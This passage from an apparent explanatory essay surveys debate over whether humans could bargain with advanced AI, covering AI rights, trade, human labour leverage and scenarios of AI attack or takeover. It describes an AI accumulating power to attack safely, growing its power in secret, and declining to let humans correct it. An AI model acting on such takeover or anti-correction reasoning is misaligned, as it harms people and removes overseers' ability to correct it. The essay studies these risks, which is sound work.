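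Mohseni replies that what humans add must be worth more than the share of resources they need to stay as well off as before. He also doubts that legal rights could protect humans once they had lost their leverage. Enforcing the law against the AI would require either another AI that cared about humans or a constraint built into the AI itself. Humans would then be relying on the enforcer's goals instead of their own bargaining power.

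Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could backfire. An AI might use its earnings to become powerful enough to attack safely, and humans would then certainly lose a war they might otherwise have won. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, including a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to record how AIs use their computing power. They would also grant the rights early, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with trade: each side will attack if it expects the other to. Giving up some control over weak AIs would be a sacrifice that signalled humans' intention to cooperate.

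In this setting, human resolve could give people some leverage. People can refuse to work, and an AI that needed skilled and willing workers would have to offer terms they would accept.

### The assumptions that divide optimists and pessimists

Optimists such as Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it had no reason to compromise. It would need weapons that worked too quickly for humans to respond, cost almost nothing, and left everything of value intact. It would also need to have no use for human labour, although the more capable an AI is, the more valuable the other work it gives up when it does a routine job itself. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade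 a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were human, and neither could expect that it would soon have no use for the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their 2025 book that a superintelligence would face no serious resistance. The reasoning is that it could avoid the slow steps that give humans leverage. Cotra considers a scenario in which a superintelligence directs laboratory research that produces tiny self-replicating machines, so it never needs hundreds of millions of robots. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop. If Cotra's scenario is possible, though, humans could lose their value as workers and their ability to do serious damage at about the same time.

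Salib and Goldstein agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that humans could not bargain with a sufficiently capable AI. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AIs considered for rights are already high-power systems, "We are dead either way." The two pairs disagree mainly about how capable an AI must be before bargaining fails, and so about whether there will first be a long period in which it works.

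| Question about AI's abilities | Answer that favours a bargain | Answer that favours a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace human labour? | Some human work stays worth more than people's upkeep | Machines do all of it more cheaply |
| What limits its output? | Advanced chips, which people can live without | Energy, land or materials, which people need |
| What would a war destroy? | A good deal that the AI wants, and perhaps the AI itself | Almost nothing it values |
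| How does its power grow? | Gradually and visibly | Suddenly or in secret |

Another optimistic view is that an AI that no longer needed humans would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes this view to Barnett (2024) and partly accepts it. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails. He also agrees that people who want only goods and services would be easy to satisfy, so an AI with limited aims would have little reason to harm them. But people who also want to be able to correct the AI are asking for something it may be unwilling to give, and they would need it to care about them to some degree. In either case, humans' safety would depend on the AI's aims, not on their own resolve.

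The third premise therefore matters only in a long contest, where it is believable. High stakes could lead people to endure a great deal, or to submit if the AI offered to spare their lives. The fourth premise fails as a general claim, because endurance wins concessions only while an AI power needs human cooperation or would suffer serious damage in a fight. During that period, people could get better terms by being willing to strike or to destroy what the AI wants. Nobody knows how long the period would last, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when AI will stop depending on human labour differ by about forty years.
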